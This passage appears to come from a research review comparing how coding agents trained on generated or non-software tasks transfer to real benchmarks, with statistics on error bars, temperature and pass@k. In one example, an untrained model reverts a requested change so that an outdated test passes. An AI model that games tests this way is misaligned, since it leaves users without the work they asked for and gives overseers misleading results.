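To compare generated tasks with real ones, Wei and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with the same settings and repositories, but on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play copy scored higher throughout training, which is strong evidence that generated repository tasks can be at least as useful as real ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating the tasks, because the self-play tasks also adapted to the solver and the model practised inserting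 bugs as well as repairing them. Adaptation probably helped, since a model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one trained with full self-play.

The kind of bug also affected how much the solver learned. With simple instructions, the injector settled into making superficial one-line changes, which helped the solver little. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling the injector to remove large pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history.

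A later study, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gain from self-play. It applied its own version of the method to Qwen3-Coder-30B, starting from 101 real issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, and part of this gain came from an initial stage of copying another model. The gain may be smaller than Wei and colleagues' 7.8 points because of the small number of source issues, the implementation or the starting model, which was a finished coding model rather than an intermediate version.

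Liang and colleagues identify one reason for slow progress. In a trial on 63 injected bugs, the model failed all four attempts on 47 and succeeded every time on three. The advantage formula shows that a task gives no training signal when every attempt has the same result, so only 13 of the 63 were useful. Their method, SWE-growth, uses a teacher to make more of the bugs useful. If the student always fails a bug and the teacher fixes it at least twice in four attempts, the student learns to copy the teacher's solution. After this step, reinforcement learning uses the bugs that the student fixes some of the time, but less often than the teacher.

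After two rounds, SWE-growth raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro by 4.0 points to 31.7%, and the score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 11.0% to 17.2%. To find out what each ingredient contributed, Liang and colleagues repeated each round with only one of them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and round | Before the round | Copying only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
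|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, round 1 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 30.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, round 2 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, round 1 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, round 2 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 17.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone added nothing on SWE-Bench Pro in the first round and 1.2 points in the second. Copying alone lowered the Terminal-Bench score in both rounds. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model, but they don't support attributing all 4.0 points to reinforcement learning.

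*BugPilot* is mostly a study of supervised training, but Sonwane and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on their generated bugs. They started with models already trained to imitate 5,621 of Claude's successful attempts at other bugs. After only 25 steps, each with 64 bugs and eight attempts per bug, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9% to 52.4%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 41.1% to 42.2%. Training the models to imitate Claude's solutions to the same new bugs instead gave 51.9% and 40.4%, so reinforcement learning did slightly better at both sizes. The gains are small because the models had already learned most of the basics through imitation.

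### Training without software tasks

A model can also improve at software work after training on tasks from another field. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B on 363 tasks in 27 categories of professional computer work, such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsing, but not software engineering. People wrote the tasks, and a program scored each one by checking the final files against a list of criteria. Although the tasks were not generated automatically, training on them raises the same question about transfer, and the study is unusual in reporting all four scores needed to measure it.

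| Test set | Number of tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same collection | 40 | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 tasks, with a gain gap of 11.7 points. The transfer ratio is 0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.16 on Terminal-Bench. Both ratios are rough because the held-out gain is seven tasks out of 40.

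The trained model also ran a formal test in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 38% before training, and its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. In one task, a PowerShell module had to start preserving certain characters, but an old test still expected the previous behaviour. The original model restored the old behaviour to pass the test, while the trained model treated the test as out of date. Similar habits would be useful in a spreadsheet task, where an agent must also keep to the original request while fixing a smaller problem.

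It is unclear how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model was first trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6, because it rarely solved the tasks itself. Mehta and colleagues did not test it between this stage and reinforcement learning. The reward also depended partly on effort. An attempt that met none of the criteria could still receive 0.40 if it made at least six tool calls, used more than three different tools and finished normally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model working longer and submitting a result more often. The tasks involved no software engineering, but they did include terminals and file systems, which coding agents use constantly.

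Two other reinforcement learning projects report wide transfer, but only to benchmarks of general tool use. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, found a gain of 11.4 points on held-out tasks from its simulated company and gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a program turns coding problems into interactive tasks by making pieces of their solutions available as tools. Training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score by 8.7 points on τ-Bench, which tests agents on jobs such as customer service. Although CodeGym's tasks come from code, this result doesn't show whether the model got better at writing software.

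### Copying solutions to generated tasks

The supervised studies do not measure how well RLVR carries over, but they help explain which parts of a generated task are useful for real work. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on four kinds of task that require running little or no code. These were finding a function from a short description and adding a comment to it, finding the code responsible for a reported issue, listing everything that a function calls, and rewriting a function whose body is missing. After being trained to imitate 4,470 solutions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 7.0% to 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, although none of the four tasks required fixing a whole issue.

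Training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on 500 function-finding solutions raised its score by 11.0 points, while training it on 491 solutions to real GitHub issues raised it by 8.8. Much of the model's difficulty was evidently in finding the right place in a repository. Before training, it edited the correct file in 4.4% of its attempts and got stuck repeating an action in two fifths of them. After training on all four tasks, it edited the correct file 62.4% of the time and hardly ever got stuck.

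Xie and colleagues then changed one feature of the training at a time and tested the results on a small set of easier SWE-bench issues. Almost all the benefit disappeared when the agent described its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file. Competition problems from LiveCodeBench did not transfer well either, even when the researchers placed them inside a dummy repository. That second result adds to the doubt that *RLVE*'s gains on LiveCodeBench would extend to repository work.

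*SERA* uses even looser tasks. Its pipeline picks a random function and prompts the teacher as if there were a bug related to it, whether or not there is one. The teacher makes a change, and a model writes a request describing it. The teacher then tries to reproduce the change from the request alone, and the student trains on the recorded attempts. Qwen3-32B improved from 24.4% to 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a larger gain than most methods with carefully tested bugs. The requests follow the format of example issues from SWE-bench Verified, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style. Shen and colleagues state that the training data contains no information about the test issues or their solutions.

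They also trained the student on tasks from a single project. After training on 8,000 attempts at changes to Django, a web framework, it solved 52.2% of the Django issues in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as its teacher. When trained on general data, it could not match the teacher even with 16,000 attempts. Xie and colleagues found no such benefit from training on the benchmark's own repositories, but they used only 500 attempts at finding functions. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so familiarity with this one project could noticeably raise a model's overall score.

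At the other extreme, *MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rebuild entire programs. The agent receives a working command-line program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The student model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned from 973 attempts by a teacher model. On ProgramBench, which sets the same type of task with 200 different programs, its average share of tests passed rose from 38.0% to 49.5%. ProgramBench is close to an in-distribution test, although it also uses real software.

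The student improved on all seven other benchmarks that the team tried. Its score rose by 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 5.9 on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.2 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and 4.9 on the 155 feature requests of FeatBench. On 200 tasks that involve translating C programs into Rust, it gained 31.0 points, far more than on the test closest to its training. The ratio of real gain to ProgramBench gain is therefore 0.4 to 0.5 for most issue fixing and 2.7 for translation. (ProgramBench gives partial credit and the others mostly don't, so these ratios are approximate.)

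Much of the improvement may come from persistence. On ProgramBench, the model took more than twice as many turns and used nearly six times as many tokens as it did before training. It also made fewer errors per command, so the extra work was not just repetition. But the measured gain would probably have been smaller under a tight token limit.

### Do more realistic bugs teach more?

Sonwane and colleagues based BugPilot on the idea that real bugs are usually accidents. They asked a coding agent to add a feature to a repository without breaking anything. If its changes made an existing test fail, the resulting code became a training task. For comparison, they told the same agent to insert subtle bugs on purpose. In both cases, a language model wrote the bug report from the failed tests.

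The causes of the accidental bugs were spread more evenly, much like those of real bugs, while the deliberate bugs clustered in a few categories, such as mistakes in tracking stored values. The deliberate bugs were closer to the benchmark in other ways.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
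| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | 70.8 | 54.6 | 41.4 |

Sonwane and colleagues compared how useful different sets of bugs are for training. They started with a Qwen3-32B model already trained to imitate solutions to other bugs, then trained copies of it on about 1,200 more solutions each. Each copy's score is an average over three runs of SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the additional solutions | Tasks solved (%) |
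|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9 |
| SWE-smith, a large set of inserted bugs | 50.5 |
| R2E-Gym, which undoes real commits | 50.7 |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9 |

Training on accidental bugs beat training on deliberate ones by 2.1 points, or about ten tasks, which modestly supports the idea that realism matters. But the accidental bugs were also harder and involved much larger changes, and either could explain the difference. Bugs based on real commits, arguably the most realistic, did no better than the accidental ones. The advantage also did not hold for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose score fell by 0.7 points after it was trained to copy solutions to accidental bugs.

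The comparison also covers only supervised training, because the team did not run reinforcement learning on the deliberate bugs. The best available test of realism under reinforcement learning is Wei and colleagues' comparison with human data, in which the generated bugs gave better results. *SERA* gives another reason to doubt that bugs must be realistic. Shen and colleagues used the same teacher as BugPilot and a similar number of examples, and training on their loosely specified changes brought Qwen3-32B to 48.5%, close to the 49.9% it reached with BugPilot's starting mixture of real commits and inserted bugs.

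### From fixing issues to other coding work

SWE-bench measures only one part of a software engineer's job, which is fixing issues. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, tested whether agents that had learned to fix issues also improved at writing tests and building libraries. On SWT-Bench, the agent receives an issue and must write a test that reproduces it. On Commit-0, it must rebuild a library whose functions are empty.

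The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by versions of it trained to copy solutions from four collections. The first three collections contain only issue-fixing tasks. The last is Zhu and colleagues' own SWE-Playground, for which language models invented 28 software projects, along with their tasks and tests.

| Training collection | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench | Commit-0 |
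|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| SWE-Playground | 31.2 | 18.1 | 10.4 |

The SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym models became much better at fixing issues but solved about two thirds fewer test-writing tasks than the original model. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 276 test-writing tasks, of which the original model solved 26 and these two solved nine each. Xie and colleagues found similar losses on a larger version of SWT-Bench. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training only on issue fixing makes agents overfit to a narrow range of tasks.

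That conclusion is broader than their results support. The SWE-smith model also trained only on issues, yet it improved at writing tests, and all three models improved at least slightly on Commit-0. The two collections that caused the losses are also the closest to real development. SWE-Gym uses real GitHub issues and R2E-Gym uses real commits, while SWE-smith's bugs are synthetic, so training on real tasks does not guarantee that a model will improve at other real tasks. Variety may have prevented losses in the SWE-smith model, because its training solutions come from 128 repositories and those of the other two from only 10 or 11.

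Training on other kinds of programming work may even help a model fix issues. In SWE-Playground, Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 213 issue-fixing solutions, and it scored 11.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 solutions to general programming tasks left the score unchanged, but also adding 211 solutions that involved writing tests or building libraries raised it to 17.0%. All of SWE-Playground's results come from training models to copy solutions, and Zhu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on its tasks to future work.

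### What real tasks yield

For comparison, Golubev and colleagues trained a model on real GitHub tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 27.6 points. About nine of those points came from training the model to copy its own successful attempts, which leaves about 19 from reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gain is nearly twice what Wei and colleagues' self-play added on the same benchmark, but the models, harnesses and amounts of training all differ.

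SWE-RL, an earlier project led by Wei, used reinforcement learning to train models on public records of how real software had changed. Sonwane and colleagues list its 70-billion-parameter model at 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The model worked within a harness that guided it through fixed stages of finding a fault, repairing it and checking the repair, so its score is not directly comparable with those of agents that explore freely.

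The next table gives the main results in percentage points, with the starting score in brackets. "Copying" means supervised training on recorded solutions, and "RL" means reinforcement learning. A dash marks a missing score. The last two rows are the runs on real tasks.

| Training tasks | Starting model | Method | Similar held-out tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
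| Self-play SWE-RL | CWM-sft | RL | – | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| BugPilot, accidental bugs | Qwen3-32B, after copying | RL | – | 2.5 (49.9) | – |
| SWE-growth | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Copying and RL | – | – | 4.0 (27.7) |
| Professional computer work | Qwen3.5-122B | Copying, then RL | 17.5 (10.0) | – | 5.8 (20.5) |
| SWE-Playground | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Copying | – | 24.2 (7.0) | – |
| Hybrid-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Copying | – | 25.4 (7.0) | – |
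| SERA | Qwen3-32B | Copying | – | 25.1 (24.4) | – |
| BugPilot, mixed bugs | Qwen3-32B | Copying | – | 26.9 (25.0) | – |
| MINDFORGE | Qwen3.6-27B | Copying | 11.5 (38.0) | 5.0 (68.8) | 5.9 (45.4) |
| SWE-Gym (real issues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Copying | – | 13.6 (7.0) | – |
| SWE-rebench (real issues) | Qwen2.5-72B | Copying, then RL | 20.5 (14.5) | 27.6 (11.4) | – |

### The pattern across studies

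Small differences between the rows mean little, because the harness can matter more than the training. BugPilot's best model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a context limit of 64,000 tokens, but only 35.0% in Shen and colleagues' comparison at 32,000. *SERA*'s model scored 54.2% and 49.5% at the same two limits, so the gap between the models was 0.4 points at the longer limit and 14.5 points at the shorter one.

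The same training data can have different effects on different models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 40.2% after training on SWE-smith's solutions. Zhu and colleagues measured its score before training at 7.0%, though in a different harness. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on SWE-smith's solutions, its score rose only from 24.4% to 25.6%.

Despite these differences, weaker models tend to gain more, on both real and generated tasks. Gains of more than 20 points came from models that started at 25% or below, while models that could already do the work gained roughly 2 to 6 points. A weak agent can improve a great deal by learning to format commands, find the right file and avoid repeating itself, and almost any repository task gives practice in these. After that, further improvement depends on harder skills, and generated tasks have added much less. Self-play SWE-RL may be a partial exception,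 though its model had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

There is much less evidence on the size of the gap. Only two of the nine results from training without real issues include a gain on similar held-out tasks for comparison. In both, the model gained two to three times as much on those tasks as on real issues, which gives transfer ratios of 0.33 to 0.51. These are at or above the top of the range in *Endless Terminals*, which trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but those two studies relied on copying a teacher. Golubev and colleagues trained on real tasks, and their model gained more on SWE-bench Verified than on new tasks from its own training source.

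For methods that insert bugs, the missing score on generated tasks would be easy to obtain. A team could set aside a few hundred generated bugs and test the model on them before and after training. Without that score, a small gain on real issues is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned little or may have learned a lot that did not carry over. Leading laboratories seldom publish scores on both generated and real tasks for their own models, so the public evidence comes almost entirely from open models that are smaller and weaker than the ones most developers use.

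## Is the gap larger than chance, and which version of the model was tested?

Many of the gains on real tasks in the studies above are one to six points, and testing the same model twice can produce a difference of that size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, ten times for each combination. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

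A small difference early in an attempt can decide the outcome. In two runs on one Django issue, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and ended with a patch that broke the code's syntax, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the issue. Both runs used temperature 0, at which a model should always pick the most probable next token, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small variations.

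### Where the random error comes from

A score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. Suppose a model attempts N tasks once each and solves a fraction p of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the model's success rate over the whole pool:

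SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points with 500 tasks and 5.3 points with 89. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of less than about two standard errors.

Chance also enters when the model writes its answers, because a model that can solve a task half the time may pass or fail it on any one attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the choice of tasks:

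total variance = variance between tasks in the success rate + average variance between attempts at one task

Researchers can estimate the last term by attempting each task several times. Averaging those attempts shrinks it, but shrinking the other term requires more tasks. Wang therefore criticises the Terminal-Bench team for basing their confidence intervals only on repeated runs. These intervals are right for performance on the benchmark's own tasks but too narrow for performance on terminal work in general.

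Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each model a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of Δ points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs. Its median in their experiment was 1.5 points, so a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per model and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers treat the 500 tasks as fixed.

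Training also adds randomness, since repeating it with a different random seed gives a different model. One training run can show that a particular model improved, but not that the recipe would work again. To test the recipe, a team has to repeat the training with different seeds and measure how much the gains vary. The size of this effect is hard to predict. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, and found that the number of statistically significant differences was higher than chance would predict on one benchmark and lower on another.

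Suppose a team trains S times and, for each training run, tests the model before and after with K attempts at each of N tasks. Roughly,

```
variance of the average gain  =  T / N  +  A / (N × K × S)  +  R / S

T   how much the true gain varies from task to task
A   luck in the attempts at a single task, before and after
R   how much the overall gain varies between training runs
```

Running more attempts per task reduces only the middle term. A team that runs its benchmark 20 times on one trained model can get a very precise estimate that would not be reproduced with another training run or another set of tasks.

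### Repeated attempts are not extra tasks

In *Endless Terminals*, Qwen2.5-7B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. With 89 tasks, this is a rise from two tasks to three. If the model attempted each task once before and once after training, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.022 × 0.978 / 89 + 0.034 × 0.966 / 89 ) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The team averaged their trained models' scores over five runs. If both scores were five-run averages and every attempt counted as a separate task, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √5, to 1.1 points. The correct standard error is roughly between 1.1 points and the single-run figure. Even at 1.1 points, the gain is only about one standard error, which is very weak evidence that the model improved.

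Repeated runs help more when the successes are spread across different tasks. A score of 3.4% over five runs is about 15 successes. If the model solved the same three tasks every time, the extra runs added no information about other tasks, but if it solved 15 different tasks once each, they were nearly as informative as new tasks.

The team's failure analysis narrows the range for Qwen3-8B. The model's score of 6.7% corresponds to about 30 successes in 445 attempts, all on 12 tasks. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Calculating from each task's average instead gives 1.8 to 2.3 points, depending on how the successes were spread over the 12 tasks. The model's gain of 5.6 points is still more than two standard errors, so it is probably real.

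The bootstrap is a common way to get such estimates. The researcher randomly draws as many tasks as the test set contains, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated scores shows the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can draw whole tasks with all their attempts rather than single attempts, which avoids counting repeated attempts at the same task as independent evidence.

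The same problem affects tasks from one family, because a model that has mastered a template will tend to solve all of its instances. If each family supplies m tasks and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then N tasks are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Zeng and colleagues' held-out test had 2,500 problems, 50 from each of 50 families. With a correlation of 0.2, these would carry as much information about unseen families as some 230 unrelated problems. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. For claims about new families, the bootstrap should therefore draw whole families, and for claims about new repositories it should draw whole repositories.

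### Pairing the scores before and after training

A model usually takes the same test before and after training, and tasks that were hard before tend to remain hard. Comparing the two results task by task removes much of the error due to the choice of tasks. With one attempt each time, suppose b tasks go from failing to passing and c go from passing to failing. Then

gain = (b − c) / N

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / N ) / N

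Mehta and colleagues' model, which trained on professional computer work, gained 42 tasks out of 731 on SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error of that gain is 1.2 points if the model newly solved 60 tasks and failed 18 it had previously solved. It rises to 1.9 points if those counts were 120 and 78, because more results changed. The unpaired formula gives 2.2 points. Readers can't tell from the published totals which case applies, so teams should release their results for each task.

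Wang gives a rule of thumb for when only total scores are available. Across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference between two models is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For Mehta and colleagues' result, this is roughly 1.6 points, so the 5.8-point gain is well beyond chance. Liang and colleagues measured a 1.4-point gain for self-play. If that result rests on single attempts, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and chance could easily explain the gain.

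Wang also reanalysed two training curves from Wei and colleagues' self-play project. The curves show the SWE-bench Verified scores of two models that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and one curve stays above the other throughout. Every point uses the same 500 tasks, so this consistent gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference was not significant without pairing the two models' results on each task. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

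### Intervals for the transfer ratio

The transfer ratio divides one uncertain gain by another, so its uncertainty depends on both. A bootstrap can estimate that uncertainty by resampling the generated tasks and the real tasks separately, keeping each task's results from before and after training together, and recalculating the ratio each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated ratios is the 95% confidence interval.

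Mehta and colleagues' model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.5 points on 40 held-out tasks, a ratio of 0.33. Without pairing, these gains have standard errors of 2.2 and 8.5 points. Treating both as normally distributed gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0 to 2. The result is therefore consistent with both almost no transfer and a gain twice as large on real tasks as on held-out ones. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small held-out set. The 11.7-point gap between the gains has a standard error of 8.8 points, so it is not clear that there was a real gap.

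The ratio is unreliable, even with a bootstrap, when the gain on generated tasks could plausibly be zero. If the gain on real tasks is 2 points, the ratio is 4 when the gain on generated tasks is 0.5 points and −4 when it is −0.5. The bootstrap ratios then jump between large positive and large negative values, so their interval is uninformative about transfer. It is better to report the two gains, each with its own interval.

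The ratio of real gain to gain on generated tasks can be informative even when the real gain is not statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 points on generated tasks, so an error of two or three points in its real gain changes the ratio by only about 0.05. Its measured ratio is 0.03, so the true ratio could well be zero, but it is clearly far below 1.

Standard confidence intervals can be too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true success rate. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When a model solves nothing, the bootstrap gives an estimated error of zero, because redrawing from 89 failures always gives 89 failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,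 an older formula that still works near 0% and 100%. For Llama's score of zero out of 89 before training, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 4.1%, which includes its later score of 2.2%.

### Random play and the choice of action

A precise score can still come from the wrong version of the model. In Procgen, a trained agent's network assigns a probability to each of 15 actions at every step. The tester can draw an action according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari tested the same trained agents both ways on unseen levels, along with an agent that acted completely at random. The table shows average scores in three of the eight games.

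| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In miner, the agents scored half as much as random play when they always chose the most probable action, but five times as much as random play under the other rule. Keshari suggests that an agent with no strong preference between actions can get stuck repeating a failing move, while random play would eventually get past the obstacle. Always choosing the most probable action helped in fruitbot, so no fixed correction converts scores under one rule into scores under the other.

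The rule for choosing actions also changes the gap between training and unseen levels. In heist, the gap was 1.54 when agents sampled their actions and 0.71 when they took the most probable one. Agents that took the most probable action did worse than random play on both sets of levels, so their smaller gap is not evidence of better generalisation.

Keshari then audited the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested their agents on unseen levels. All eleven sampled the actions, but nine did not explicitly set the rule for choosing actions in their testing code. Six reported running averages collected during training, which combine results from successive versions of the agent. Readers would often have to trace the code to learn which version of an agent a score describes, though the audit does not show that any published score is wrong.

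### Temperature and trivial solutions in code tests

For a code model, the equivalent choice is the temperature, which sets how often the model picks something other than its most probable next token. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained with reinforcement learning for agentic coding. The recommended temperature is 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE-Preview. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved, averaged over ten runs.

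| Harness | Temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | Recommended | 23.9 | 34.4 | 10.5 |
| R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 19.2 | −3.1 |
| nano-agent | Recommended | 16.4 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| nano-agent | 0 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

In the R2E-Gym harness, which DeepSWE's developers also used in training, the gain is positive at one temperature and negative at another. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because with ten runs of each model it contributes a standard error of only about 0.7 points. The same training could therefore have a positive or negative transfer ratio, depending on the temperature. Another coding model in the study, Devstral-2, scored almost the same at both of its temperatures, so a tester can't tell in advance whether the temperature will matter.

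Lowering the temperature is also a poor way to reduce random error. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variation between attempts disappears, but the variation between questions triples, and repeating the runs can't reduce it. A better approach is to keep the temperature at which people will use the model and run the test more times. The same temperature should be used for the generated and the real tasks, as in *Endless Terminals*, which used 0.6 for both training and testing.

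A trivial submission can play the part of random play. For a repository task it might be the unchanged code, and for a programming puzzle a function that always returns the same value. Doing nothing scores zero on *Endless Terminals* tasks, but other tasks have a much higher floor. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' models had to pick the one correct program out of two to five, so guessing would succeed 20% to 50% of the time. If one test set offered two candidates per question and another offered five, a model that only guessed would show a gap of 30 points. Subtracting the trivial score from each set removes this:

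level gap above the floor = (g₁ − trivial score on generated tasks) − (r₁ − trivial score on real tasks)

Keshari notes that random play is a weak baseline and that repeating the best single action would be a stricter one. For code, testers could likewise score several trivial submissions and use the highest score as the baseline.

### When pass@1 and pass@k disagree

Most of the scores so far count single attempts, or pass@1. A developer who can generate many solutions and test them may care more about pass@k. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

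pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt. After training, it has a 50% chance on half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 25%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%. Whether the training appears to have worked very well or done serious damage therefore depends on which measure is used.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better on single attempts, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model also assigned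 fairly high probability to a sample of the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that current RLVR adds no new solutions. Copying a stronger model, however, extended the range of problems that a model could solve.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In its tests, the RLVR model was ahead at every k up to 1,024 when only answers with correct reasoning counted. The objection is reasonable for mathematics, where an answer may be a single number, although Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them. It is much weaker for programming, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

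Another explanation is that the pattern is real but results from the training method. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard RLVR gets no signal from the very problems that would extend a model's range, because every attempt fails. A curriculum that makes these problems solvable for the model could therefore add ability. Results on the Manufactoria puzzles support this, since partial credit helped a model master a family of puzzles it had always failed.

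Both sides assumed that the two curves cross. Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Scores at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that the curves cross. Yang instead took the difference between the two models on each problem and built a confidence band for all values of k at once. Yang counted a crossover as established only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models.

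The limit on answer length could also create or hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 31% of its answers and its trained version on 12%, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model could finish most of its answers, and a significant crossover appeared. On a set of 542 short programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, two trained models scored higher than their base model on single attempts, and there was no significant crossover. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both trained models scored lower than the base model at every k up to 64.

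Some crossovers remained under the stricter test. On 1,060 new mathematics problems with the 32,000-token limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell significantly behind their base model at large k, while two with 7 billion did not. Yang traced the loss to the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. For example, before training, one model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved the first 105 times and never solved the second.

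RLVR can therefore concentrate a model's ability and lose some solutions, but it doesn't always do so, and the evidence for code is limited. A study of transfer should report pass@1 and at least one larger k on both test sets, with the same answer limits. If the budget is fixed, more of it should go to adding problems than to adding attempts per problem. In Yang's simulations, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each detected a real loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each.

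### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and the result can depend on which one is tested. Yue and colleagues tested one run on its 2,000 mathematics training problems and on 821 new problems from the same collection. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
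| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
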